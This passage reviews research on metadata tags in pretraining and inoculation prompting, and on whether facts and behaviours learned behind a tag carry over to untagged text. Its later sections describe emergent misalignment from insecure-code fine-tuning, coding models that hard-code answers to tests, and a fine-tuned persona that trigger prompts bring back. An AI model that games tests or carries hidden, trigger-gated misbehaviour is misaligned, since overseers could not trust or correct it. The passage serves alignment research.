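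The models learned to translate almost perfectly. In the largest models, the loss on the second half of a pair fell to about 0.005 even when pairs were a small share of the data, which means these models predicted almost every token with near certainty. But this did little to improve predictions on ordinary text. With two copies, the loss on new text got slightly worse as Howe and Wingate added more pairs. With eight copies, the loss did not improve until pairs made up half of the training data, and then the gap to the single-vocabulary model shrank by roughly half.

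The same pattern appeared in a smaller model trained with an extra objective that pushed together its activations for different copies of the same passage. The objective closed more than 80% of the gap with six or eight copies, about a quarter with four, and none with two. Howe and Wingate have no definite explanation for why the methods work better with more copies.

A model's ability to convert text from one language or format to another is poor evidence that it can use knowledge learned in one when working in the other. The same is probably true of tags. A model might be able to rewrite a rude forum post as a polite news story when the post is in the prompt, but this would not show that it can use what it learned from such posts when none is in the prompt.

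Howe and Wingate also studied two formats within English. They invented 15,000 people and trained 35-million-parameter models on facts about them, written as biographies, as questions with answers, or as both. They then tested how well the models recalled the facts in the biography format.

| Training data | Recall in the biography format |
|---|---|
| Biographies only | 83.8% |
| Biographies and questions, separate vocabularies | 51.5% |
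| Biographies and questions, one vocabulary | 18.8% |

These figures measure recall in a format the models had trained on, not transfer. Howe and Wingate interpret them as the result of competition for space in the model. They chose the number of people so that a model of this size could not easily memorise everything, and the models that saw questions learned to answer them almost perfectly at the expense of the biographies. Separate vocabularies reduced the damage by keeping the two formats from interfering with each other, but they also blocked transfer, with recall across formats at about 0%.

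When different forms of the same content share parameters, learning one form can make a model worse at another by using up the available capacity. Tagged and untagged documents have nearly everything in common, so they could compete in the same way. It is unclear how much this matters in larger models.

### Facts removed from Persian text

Invented facts are rare by design and appear only in documents that the experimenters wrote. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead used real facts and removed them from the training data in one language. They continued pretraining an English model of 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian. In the strictest version, they first deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 test facts.

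Each test item was a Persian sentence in five versions that differed only in the answer, such as the city where Albert Einstein died. The version to which the model gave the highest probability counted as its choice. The wrong answers were plausible, for example other large Iranian cities for an Iranian's birthplace. Guessing would score 20%, but the English model scored 26.0% before training on any Persian, so 26.0% is the more realistic baseline.

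| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Mentions of the subjects replaced with neutral sentences | 28.0% |
| All mentions of the subjects removed | 32.4% |
| Only sentences with both subject and answer removed | 40.0% |
| Full corpus | 46.6% |
| A similar amount of other text removed | 47.2% |

With all mentions removed, the model scored 6.4 points above the floor, which is the main evidence of transfer from English. In Persian, the model also got right 39.9% of the facts it knew in English and 24.4% of those it didn't, whereas the original English model showed almost no such difference.

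The model scored 51.6% on the same facts in English. A model trained only on Persian scored 32.8% in English, which can serve as the floor, so the gain in English is 18.8 points. This gives a rough transfer ratio of 6.4 ÷ 18.8, or about a third, but the figure is very uncertain because there were only 500 questions.

It is still much higher than the scores for Arabic and English, and frequency may explain the difference. Gaber and colleagues showed a model each invented fact at most 1,000 times per language. Oji and colleagues found that transfer was close to the floor for subjects with fewer than 1,000 mentions in the English corpus. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, the model correctly answered in Persian about 46% to 51% of the facts it knew in English. Twenty posts about Tilbrook would be at the bottom of this frequency range. If transfer across a tag depended on frequency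 as transfer into Persian does, rare facts would be the least likely to transfer.

In the same experiment, deleting only the sentences that stated a fact left the model with much of its ability to answer. Oji and colleagues suspect that it inferred the fact from neighbouring sentences. A test of whether knowledge of Tilbrook's birthplace transfers across a tag would therefore have to remove hints from untagged text as well as direct statements. Neutral mentions can also affect the result. Replacing the deleted sentences with bland ones that kept the subject's name lowered accuracy from 32.4% to 28.0%, perhaps because the model built a separate, shallow representation of the name in Persian. Adding neutral untagged sentences about Tilbrook, so that her name doesn't act as a cue for the forum, might reduce transfer in the same way.

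Transfer between languages seems to begin early. In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages over 400,000 training steps. How often a fact appeared in a language's text best predicted whether the model knew it in that language. But the model also answered some rare facts correctly, and Liu and colleagues attribute most of these successes to transfer from English. In Arabic, Greek and Korean, the model got more than 60% of these facts right within the first 20,000 steps.

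This is weaker evidence than the Persian experiment. Liu and colleagues changed nothing in the training data, and they selected rare facts that the model got right at the end of training, so its accuracy on them had to rise at some point. Many of the facts also had few possible answers, such as a country's continent, which makes lucky guesses more common. The timing is still useful because, if transfer across a tag also develops early, developers could look for it in intermediate versions of a model instead of waiting for the finished one.

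### Stored in one format, asked for in another

A change of format can block recall even within a single language. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with sentences such as "She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ." They trained small models from scratch on the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and asked them about the other half.

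When each person had only one biography and the sentences always came in the same order, the models could recite the biographies but could answer hardly any of the questions. Larger models, longer training and different fine-tuning settings did not help. The models did much better when the pretraining data included several differently worded biographies per person or biographies with shuffled sentences.

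Allen-Zhu and Li found with probes that when a model was trained on varied biographies of each person, the person's attributes were almost entirely present in its activations at the person's name. When it was trained on a single biography of each person, the attributes were spread over the other words of the text. A likely reason is that by the time the model reaches the town "Princeton", it has already read the person's name and date of birth, and the data has 67,200 possible dates. The whole passage identifies the person, so the model can learn to predict the town from the passage instead of from the name. Recall then fails when a question gives the name without the rest of the passage.

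A tag also comes before the fact in every training document, so a model could learn to depend on it in the same way. But a tag is the same for everyone it marks, so it can't help the model tell Tilbrook from other people on the forum. The model therefore gains much less from tying her birthplace to the tag than from tying an invented person's town to a date of birth.

Two other results are encouraging for facts like Tilbrook's. Allen-Zhu and Li found that training on varied biographies of some people, whom they call celebrities, also helped the models answer questions about people with only one biography. A web corpus contains plenty of famous people, so a model trained on it probably learns to attach facts to names before it reads about Tilbrook. Including questions in pretraining also helped: models trained on all the biographies and on questions about half of the people correctly answered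 86.6% of questions about the other half, or 77.7% when a language model had written the biographies in a more natural style. Ordinary web text contains many untagged questions and answers, which might have a similar effect.

A study of larger models had similar results. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on many kinds of data and found that knowledge from questions and answers generalised much better than knowledge from documents or articles, even when they controlled for the amount of information and for rewording. The models had more trouble retaining numbers than categories, so Tilbrook's date of birth might be harder to recall than her birthplace. They also struggled to use newly learned facts in multi-step reasoning, even after training on similar examples.

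Recall can fail in this way even in very capable models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as *encoded* if the model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it in the original article, and as *known* if the model could answer four questions about it, two that followed the article's order and two that reversed the relation.

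GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. The gap between famous and obscure facts was only a few points for encoding, but often more than 25 points for recall. The models also did worse on reversed questions when they had to produce the answer themselves, but not when they could choose it from a list.

The definitions account for part of the gap, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two tasks, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. The original passage, about 100 words long, might also help the model guess. But neither of these explains why the gap is so much larger for obscure facts than for famous ones. Calderon and colleagues conclude that recall depends heavily on how closely a question resembles the text in which the model learned the fact.

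Difficulty in producing an answer doesn't explain the near-zero scores for two copies of English, because Gaber and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, which are the easier kind.

### A tag compared with a language or a format

None of these experiments measured transfer across a tag, so applying their results to tagged pretraining is an inference. A tag is a much smaller change than a new language in the respect that mattered most to Gaber and colleagues, because tagged and untagged text use the same embedding for each word, and training can't make two versions of it diverge. In the 360-million-parameter model, where each embedding has 960 numbers, the second copy of English added about 63 million parameters, while a tag would add only 960.

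The closest comparison is the row in which matching tokens shared 99.9% of their embeddings. Each token had only one number of its own, which the model could in principle have used to tell the copies apart, but the score was still 99.0%. So a model can be able to distinguish two sources and still use facts from one in the other.

In the experiments with copied vocabularies, the two copies of English had the same kind of content, so the model gained nothing by treating them differently. A language model does gain by treating rude forum posts differently from other text, and in the two-parameter model this could also reduce the transfer of facts. The experiments can't rule this out.

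Differences in format may hinder transfer more than differences in language. Tags tend to mark a particular kind of writing, such as forum arguments, while users ask questions in another kind. A model that fails to answer an untagged question about Tilbrook may have learned to depend on the tag, or it may be unable to recall from a question what it learned from an argument.

An experimenter could separate the two by testing every combination. Suppose that the model has five towns to choose from, so that guessing gives 20%, and that it gets these scores:

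| | Completing a forum-style sentence | Answering a question |
|---|---|---|
| With the tag | 90% | 60% |
| Without the tag | 85% | 55% |

The transfer ratio is 65 ÷ 70, or 0.93, for forum sentences alone and 35 ÷ 40, or 0.88, for questions alone. Comparing a tagged forum sentence with an untagged question gives a ratio of 35 ÷ 70, or 0.5. This overstates how much of the gain depends on the tag, because most of the loss comes from the change in format. The tagged question is also an imperfect control, since the model may never have seen the tag in front of a question during training.

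The experimenter should also run the test with the model reasoning in writing before it answers. Calderon and colleagues found that such reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, with the largest gains on obscure facts and reversed questions. If the same is true of facts from tagged documents, a model might seem not to know a dangerous fact when it answers immediately but still produce it after a few paragraphs of reasoning.

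## Skills learned in pretraining with metadata tags

Pretraining also teaches a language model skills, such as following an argument, choosing the sensible ending to a story or answering a quiz question in the expected format. The model should be able to use these skills without the tag more easily than it can recall Agnes Tilbrook's birthplace, because her birthplace appears only on the forum, while every untagged page gives the model more practice in reading and reasoning. In the two-parameter model, this practice corresponds to untagged examples with a target of 1, which increase the parameter that acts in every context.

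Most studies of tags in pretraining measure skills rather than single facts. They compare a model trained on tagged documents with one trained on the same documents without tags, and they test both without tags. This shows whether tagging still helps when the tag is absent. Calculating a transfer ratio would also require a baseline model that never saw the documents.

### Web addresses on nine tenths of the text

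Gao and colleagues trained the best of their four models on 160 billion tokens of filtered web text. They put web addresses above the documents for the first 90% of training and left them out for the last 10%, which they call the *cooldown*. The test prompts contained five worked examples and no address.

The model trained with web addresses averaged 56.7%, one point higher than a model trained the ordinary way on the same amount of data. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same score, so the addresses saved a third of the data. The gain was 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters, 0.6 points for models with 3 and 8 billion, and about one point on two other web corpora.

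These gains are small, so Gao and colleagues estimated the noise by repeating the last 10% of the ordinary model's training three times on different data. The three versions' average scores had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. Fully separate runs would probably vary more, since these versions shared most of their training. Still, a consistent gain across model sizes and corpora is unlikely to be chance.

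The model's improvement at answering questions also didn't come from predicting ordinary text better. On unseen text without addresses, the model trained with addresses had a *perplexity* (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 13.3, compared with 13.2 for the ordinary model and 12.9 for the one trained on 240 billion tokens.

Addresses still affected the model after the cooldown. Gao and colleagues made up a suitable address for each benchmark, such as www.factquizmaster.com, and adding it to the prompt raised the average score from 56.7% to 57.2%. The model trained without addresses only went from 55.7% to 55.8%. Training with addresses therefore raised the average by 1.4 points when the prompt had an address and by 1.0 points when it didn't, so about 70% of the benefit remained without the tag.

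### What the untagged phase adds

Without a cooldown the average fell by more than five points, and most of that loss came from two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | No addresses | Address on every document | Addresses, then cooldown |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 64.8% | 37.2% | 63.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 42.7% | 28.8% | 44.1% |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 75.1% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
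| MMLU (exam questions) | 36.1% | 33.9% | 36.3% |
| PIQA (physical common sense) | 74.3% | 72.9% | 73.4% |
| Average of all ten | 55.7% | 50.3% | 56.7% |

On the eight benchmarks other than CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, the average score fell by only 1.6 points, and one score rose. For most of what the benchmarks measure, the model could therefore use what it had learned from tagged documents almost immediately, without having trained on any untagged ones.

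The two large drops seem to come from the always-tagged model being unable to use its knowledge in these prompts, rather than lacking it. An ordinary model scores 56.0% on CommonsenseQA after only 16 billion tokens, while the always-tagged model scored 37.2% after ten times as many. It may have had trouble with the format of the questions, although that wouldn't explain why it did so well on ARC-Easy.

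The cooldown restored these scores with 16 billion tokens of untagged text. A new model trained on that much text averages 48.7%, and an ordinary model gains only 0.7 points from its last 16 billion tokens. The model that switched to untagged text for its last 16 billion tokens finished 6.4 points ahead of the one that kept its addresses to the end. The content of the cooldown documents can't account for most of this difference, so the cooldown must mainly have made existing abilities usable without an address. Gao and colleagues used different documents for the cooldown, so the model wasn't rereading the same pages with the addresses removed.

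A longer cooldown didn't help. The average was 56.7% with a cooldown of 10%, 56.8% with 20% and 56.2% with 30%. Gao and colleagues tried nothing shorter than 10%, so the minimum effective length is unknown. They also didn't study how tags interact with the later training that makes a model a chat assistant. That training usually has no such tags, so it might partly serve the same purpose as the cooldown.

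A cooldown's effect is less clear for a fact like Tilbrook's birthplace, which the cooldown documents never mention. In the two-parameter model it would do nothing, because an untagged example produces no gradient for b or γ and raises a only for the item it mentions. But if the always-tagged model's problem is general, such as unfamiliarity with text that starts without an address, training on any untagged text could make all its facts easier to recall. An experimenter could test this by putting invented facts only in the tagged phase and asking the model about them just before and just after the cooldown.

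### Which labels speed up training

Web addresses are unusually informative labels, much more so than tags that mark documents as toxic. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) compared several kinds of label in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, training 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages. They put each label between two special marker tokens and left the markers empty for 10% of the text. They also used empty markers at test time, so the models had seen blank labels throughout training.

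They tried the full web address, a score for how educational the page was, and a label that combined one of 24 topics with one of 24 formats, such as a personal blog. These are the average scores on nine benchmarks:

| Label in training | No examples in the prompt | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| Web address | 46.9% | 47.8% |
| Quality score | 45.8% | 46.6% |
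| Topic and format | 46.3% | 46.7% |
| Web address and quality score | 45.8% | 46.1% |

Only the address helped, and with it the model needed 60 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's score at 100 billion. But the gain appeared only when the prompt contained worked examples, which agrees with the earlier experiments on artificial languages. Users rarely include examples, so a gain on this kind of benchmark may not reach them.

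Adding a quality score to the address cancelled the benefit. Fan and colleagues suggest that a model uses the addresses to group documents in its own way, which may differ from how the researchers' labels group them.

Putting an address suited to each benchmark in the prompt raised the score of the model trained with addresses from 47.8% to 48.3%. This model beat the ordinary model by 1.1 points without an address and 1.6 points with one. About 70% of the gain thus remained without an address, as in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, although the gains are so small that the close agreement is partly luck.

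Fan and colleagues also tried the cooldown recipe but could not reproduce its benefit. Their model scored 46.7%, the same as the ordinary model. Their data, model and testing software were all different, which might explain the result. There is therefore stronger evidence for adding addresses than for saving the untagged text until the end.

Later that year, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) revised the finding about labels, using the same kind of model and data. It replaced the rounded quality score, which had only three values in this corpus, with one at least ten times finer. It also replaced the 576 fixed combinations of topic and format with free-form descriptions that a language model wrote for each document. Both finer labels raised the average to 47.3%, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary model and 47.7% for the model with web addresses. Each model whose labels helped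 was run three times, so these gains are more reliable than those from single runs. Fan and colleagues conclude that a label speeds up training only if it divides the documents finely enough.

This fits two results that Gao and colleagues had already reported. Short topic phrases such as "technology leader biography" gave 56.6%, almost as good as the 56.7% from addresses, while bare endings such as "org" gave 56.2%. Replacing each address with its own random string also gave 56.7%, so the label doesn't need to mean anything. The benefit seems to come from showing the model which documents belong together.

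A tag that only separates flagged from unflagged text is the coarsest possible label, so a developer shouldn't expect it to speed up training. But coarse labels did little harm. With five examples in the prompt, models trained on coarse quality scores or topics scored within 0.1 points of the ordinary model when the label was blank.

### "Good" and "bad" tokens

Korbak and colleagues had earlier compared their "good" and "bad" tokens, a coarse tag, with filtering out the unwanted text. They filtered by discarding the worst-scoring documents and repeating the rest until the model had trained on the same number of tokens. They made this comparison for three kinds of unwanted text: toxic language, personal information, and Python code that breaks the language's style guide.

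Tagging reduced the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011 with little loss of general ability. The tagged models were slightly more accurate than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage. They also came closest to ordinary models on a set of language tasks after fine-tuning. Korbak and colleagues also measured ability by how far each model's predictions diverged from those of GPT-3 or, for code, a larger coding model. By this measure, filtering reduced ability more than any other method on personal information and code. On programming problems, however, filtering was the only method that matched the ordinary model, and only when the model had 100 attempts at each problem.

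These results show that a model can learn from text marked "bad" and use what it learned in other contexts, but most of those contexts were tagged. The prompts began with the "good" token in both the comparison with GPT-3 and the programming problems. In the GPT-3 comparison on ordinary prose, the token appeared only once, at the start, whereas the models had trained with one before nearly every sentence. This mismatch probably caused the penalty, which shrank when 1% of sentences were left untagged. Later studies left 10% of the text untagged.

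Google reportedly had good results on toxicity with its PaLM 2 model after adding control tokens to only a fraction of the pretraining data. Web addresses can also steer toxicity. When Gao and colleagues put en.wikipedia.org at the start of the prompt, their model's text became less toxic, and the reduction was larger than in a model trained without addresses.

Even after the cooldown, the model's measured skill also depended partly on the web address placed before the question. On CommonsenseQA with no worked examples, it scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% after the address of a trivia website and 53.6% after that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive content.

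### Room for useful facts

A tag can also affect how much a model stores. In a 2024 study, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated how many bits of knowledge they held. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times.

They then mixed the biographies with text that contained no useful knowledge, at a ratio of seven junk tokens for each useful one. With 100 exposures per fact, the model's capacity for the useful facts fell by a factor of 20. A model with 100 million parameters, which could otherwise have held about 100 million bits, would have held about 5 million. When a special token preceded every useful passage, capacity fell only by a factor of 2, to about 50 million bits in the same example. The model learned from the training data alone that the token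 marked useful text.

Without the token, capacity fell more when facts were rarer, by a factor of 3 with 300 exposures per fact but only 1.3 with 1,000. Tilbrook's birthplace appears in only twenty posts, although a large model may have more spare capacity than these experiments simulate.

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the token to the domain name on a web page, and Gao and colleagues suggest that their models may likewise learn to prioritise documents from useful sources. If so, a model that learned to associate a tag with junk might store less from the pages that carry it. That would lower its accuracy on Tilbrook's birthplace both with and without the tag, so the transfer ratio could stay the same while the amount of knowledge fell. The reliability tags that Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied had a similar effect on learning. But the capacity results concern how much a model stores, so they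 don't show how much it can recall when the token is absent.

### What a prefix takes over

Several of these findings fit a simple explanation, in which the model predicts what it can from the tag and its shared weights learn the rest. Zhang and colleagues, who fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical textbooks, base this explanation on p(x) = p(x | c) · p(c), where c is a property that the text reveals, such as being about medicine. A model can fit the textbooks by raising either factor. Raising p(c) means expecting medicine everywhere, and training does this quickly because it helps with every document at once. Most of the knowledge is in p(x | c), such as what follows "There are two types of bones" in an anatomy book. Putting c in a prefix and leaving the prefix out of the loss removes p(c), so expecting medicine in every context no longer lowers the loss.

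This also explains why a random string worked about as well as a sentence naming the topic. With an arbitrary string a as the prefix, the model learns

p(x | a) = p(x | c, a) · p(c | a)

and the factor p(c | a) is the learned association between the string and medicine. In one example from Zhang and colleagues, a random string made the word "CPU" more likely before fine-tuning, presumably because such strings are common in technical text. After fine-tuning, the same string made "bone" more likely.

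For the 7-billion-parameter model, a prefix that named the topic also reduced the norm of the loss gradient on the textbooks from 1.93 to 1.13. After five passes through the textbooks, the model's predictions on general web text had moved less than half as far from the original model's as they did when it was trained without the prefix. Yet the models learned the textbooks' content equally well with or without the prefix, much as DOCTAG lowered salience but not belief.

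Results on common-sense questions fit this account less well. An address can predict a page's topic and style but not the answers to these questions, so the account implies that the ability to answer them should go into the shared weights and work without an address. But the always-tagged model lost more than 27 points on CommonsenseQA when the address was absent, which suggests that some of this ability had come to depend on the tag.

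The account also doesn't explain the faster training. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan and colleagues put labels after the documents in some runs, so that the model had to predict the label from the text. A label placed there can't account for any of the text before it, but detailed topic labels still raised the average to 47.3%, as much as they did at the front. Putting the same five meaningless tokens in front of 90% of the text raised it to 47.1%, although tokens that never vary carry no information about a particular document. The two empty markers alone gave no gain. The model's attention to the five tokens differed between high-quality and low-quality documents. Probes also predicted a document's topic, quality and author more accurately from the activations of models trained with metadata than from those of an ordinary model. Labels may therefore help by encouraging the model to represent what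 kind of document it is reading, which changes what the shared weights learn.

The fine-tuning evidence is also limited. The medical textbooks contained only 25.7 million tokens, and Zhang and colleagues caution that the effect may not hold at billions of tokens. They tested recall and basic understanding, and left open whether the models could use the knowledge in more complex reasoning.

The account therefore seems sound for topic and style but less reliable for skills, which can depend on a tag if the model is never trained on them without it. This is a smaller risk for a developer who flags 5% of a corpus than it was for Gao and colleagues, whose model always saw tags, because the other 95% trains the model without the tag. The exception is a skill that appears only in the flagged documents, such as a dangerous laboratory procedure, because the untagged text would train the model's general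 reading and reasoning but not the procedure itself.

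## When learned behaviour stays behind the tag

The strongest evidence that a tag can help keep learned behaviour from carrying over to untagged text comes from inoculation prompting. In this method, an instruction in the training examples asks for an unwanted trait so that the model shows the trait less when the instruction is absent. The instruction acts as a tag, but the model already understands it, whereas a pretraining tag usually means nothing to the model at first.

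### Spanish, capitals and cheating code

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to school maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. Afterwards the model answered general questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. They then repeated the training with "You always speak in Spanish" before the Spanish examples only. When tested without that instruction, the model never answered in Spanish and reliably answered in French. A French instruction before the French examples had the reverse effect.

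The transfer ratio is not much use here. GPT-4.1 presumably speaks Spanish on request even before fine-tuning, so the gain in the tagged context is close to zero, and dividing by it gives a meaningless number.

The French examples had no instruction, so they taught the model what to do without one. A second experiment had no such examples. Every training answer was in Spanish and in capital letters, and came after the Spanish instruction. When tested without the instruction, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals, though less often than after ordinary fine-tuning. Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model, did not show this drop in capitals.

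The method also works on harmful behaviour. Fine-tuning a model on code with hidden security flaws can make it misbehave on subjects unrelated to code, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Tan and colleagues produced this effect with three datasets, and putting "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the training examples nearly eliminated it each time. When tested without the instruction, the models still showed the narrow habit from their training data, such as writing flawed code.

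A skill can carry over to prompts without the tag even when every training example of it is a bad one. Wichers and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen 2 7B on coding solutions that all cheated by hard-coding the answer to the one test shown in the question. During training, they added instructions that asked for such solutions. With two of the four instructions they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions after fine-tuning than before, judged by the shown test and two hidden ones. They think it learned to write proper code and follow instructions from these examples without learning to cheat.

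### Two explanations

One explanation is the one that Wichers and colleagues give, that the instruction already accounts for the trait and leaves training little to change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) expresses the idea as a formula. For a reply y to a question x, let

A = log₂ p₀(y | x, instruction) − log₂ p₀(y | x)

where p₀ is the model before training. A is how much more likely the instruction makes the reply, in bits, and training no longer has to supply that part.

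Suppose all the training answers are in Spanish and in capital letters, and the original model answers an English question in Spanish with probability 0.001, or 0.95 if instructed to use Spanish. The choice of language then contributes about 10 bits of loss without the instruction and 0.07 bits with it. The instruction doesn't make capitals any more likely, so the loss on capitals remains, and training reduces it by changing the shared weights. If this explanation is right, skills and other traits in the examples should transfer as usual to prompts without the instruction.

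The other explanation is that the model learns to behave one way after the instruction and another way without it, and the instruction is just a trigger. An arbitrary string would then work equally well, and everything else the examples teach would, like the trait, appear only after the trigger.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, draw much the same distinction. They reserve "inoculation" for an effect that falls mainly on the unwanted trait, and call the indiscriminate kind of gating "conditionalization". Several observations would help to tell the two apart:

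| Test | If the instruction accounts for the trait | If the model splits between contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Train with an irrelevant prompt instead | The trait spreads as usual | The trait stays behind the prompt |
| Look for wanted traits and skills without the instruction | They are there | They are weak or missing |
| Word the instruction differently in each example | The unwanted trait still stays back | Everything spreads again |
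| Ask for a trait the original model can't show | The instruction fails to hold it back | The instruction still holds it back |
| Bring the instruction back after training | The trait is about as strong as before training | The trait can be much stronger |

The controls in the original studies favour the first explanation. In the experiment with flawed code, neither a coding prompt that didn't mention the flaws nor a meaningless trigger string prevented the wider misbehaviour. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions unrelated to cheating worked much worse than those that asked for it. Across four other experiments, the better an instruction brought out the behaviour in the original model, the better it held the behaviour back after training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. The Qwen 2 experiment is an exception, because none of the instructions made the original model cheat,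 yet some still worked.

A prompt can also get the necessary meaning from training, as a pretraining tag would have to. Tan and colleagues first taught Qwen2.5-7B to answer in Spanish after "You are Bob" and in capitals after "You are Alice". When they fine-tuned it on answers in capitalised Spanish, "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as the plain instruction had, but "You are Alice" had a weaker effect on the capitals.

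Inoculation prompting fails most clearly when the training data teaches a skill that the model didn't have. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, fine-tuned a model on French answers in a cipher that shifts each letter by an amount depending on its position in the word. The original model couldn't write in this cipher when asked, so no instruction could account for the answers, and inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher. The method also failed to suppress hate speech in a model that refused to produce any on request.

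Facts are like the cipher in this respect, because a tag can't supply Agnes Tilbrook's birthplace. So if the first explanation is right, a tag should do little to keep her birthplace out of ordinary answers.

### Fixed prompts and varied ones

Riché and Warncke looked for evidence of splitting by repeating and extending seven experiments from the two original papers. In one, they had a model answer about 10,000 requests while showing two traits, such as writing in French and being playful, and fine-tuned a Qwen2.5 chat model on the answers. They treated one trait as wanted and the other as unwanted. Only about three quarters of the answers meant to be in French were in French.

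The experiment compared four kinds of text placed before the training requests. Two asked for the unwanted trait, one always in the same words and the other in thousands of different wordings. The other two were a neutral instruction ("Give a response to the following message:") and an irrelevant statement, such as a fact about bismuth.

The fixed request suppressed both traits, and the irrelevant statements suppressed some of the traits partly or completely. When Riché and Warncke tested the models with nothing in front of the question, the fixed request and the irrelevant statements suppressed both traits entirely. Varying the wording brought back most of the wanted trait and raised the unwanted one only slightly.

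They then rated how clearly each effect appeared in each experiment:

| Training data | Irrelevant prompts held back some traits | Fixed instruction also held back the wanted trait | Varied wording restored the wanted trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of styles | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| Spanish and capitals | No | Strong | Strong |
| Bad medical advice | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Insecure code | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
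| Reward hacking | Moderate | Strong | Strong |
| Toxic replies in debates | Moderate | Moderate | Inconclusive |
| Coding problems | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |

In the three misalignment experiments, the wanted trait was the narrow habit that the examples taught, such as writing insecure code, and the unwanted trait was broad misbehaviour. Varying the instruction's wording usually weakened the protection against broad misbehaviour. It removed all of the protection for insecure code and most of it for reward hacking. If the instruction had worked simply by explaining the trait, a reworded instruction should have worked too.

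In the Spanish experiment, by contrast, irrelevant prompts made both traits appear more often on general questions, which surprised Riché and Warncke.

Some gating appeared even with ordinary prompts. In the insecure code experiment, training with Qwen's default system prompt and testing with "You are a helpful assistant" significantly lowered broad misbehaviour, compared with using the same prompt both times. Riché and Warncke add that even the special tokens around a system prompt can have this effect. Any feature that all the training examples share can work as a tag, even if the developers didn't intend it.

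Some results also occur because the model learns almost nothing in training. If an instruction asks for everything the examples show, the model can already predict them, so it has little to learn from them. Riché and Warncke suspect this happened with several prompts that seemed to work well, including one that asked for harmful medical advice.

These results come from small chat models and short fine-tuning runs, with one run per data point. Riché and Warncke conclude that inoculation prompting, when it works well, mainly involves an effect specific to the unwanted trait, along with some indiscriminate gating. They could not determine how much each contributes.

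A pretraining tag resembles the fixed irrelevant prompts in these experiments more than it resembles an instruction, so the indiscriminate kind of gating is more relevant here. Varying the tag's wording might therefore help a developer who wants the content of flagged pages to transfer. The amount of data could matter too. Suppression grew with dataset size for pairs of styles, but there was no clear trend for Spanish and capitals.

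Whether the loss includes the prompt may also make a difference. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) finds that inoculation prompting suppresses the other traits in the examples more strongly when the loss includes the prompt's tokens. Slocum and colleagues found a similar result for belief in claims tagged with DOCTAG.

### Prompts that bring the behaviour back

A trait that doesn't appear in ordinary answers may still be in the model. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, along with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions all asked for the answer in an unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time.

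They then trained ten models on the same data with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without the instruction, seven of the ten said "Hitler" at most 1% of the time. With it, the models where the method had worked said "Hitler" close to 100% of the time. The instruction names nobody, so it is very unlikely to have produced this answer before training, and the rate was far higher than after ordinary fine-tuning. Both facts fit the idea of a split model.

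Other prompts triggered the behaviour in some of the models. After "When roleplaying, be funny!" some models never claimed to be Hitler, while others did so 90% of the time. Even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" brought the claim back at substantial rates. A more specific instruction, which asked for the kind of answer a well-known twentieth-century person might give, suppressed the name in every run, and only very similar prompts restored it. Dubiński and colleagues present these cases as examples of what can happen and do not claim that either is typical.

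The behaviour returned less often when the instruction had really produced the training answers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions. When the experimenters put the instruction back, about 12% of the model's replies to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 itself had written the training answers under that instruction, compared with about 22% if another model had written them. Benign or opposite versions of the instruction did not bring out misaligned replies in the model trained on its own answers. This fits the idea that an instruction leaves a model less to learn when it explains the examples better. However, training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

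In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models on harmful advice with the malicious-assistant instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt, 48.1% with the training instruction, and at rates in between with other prompts.

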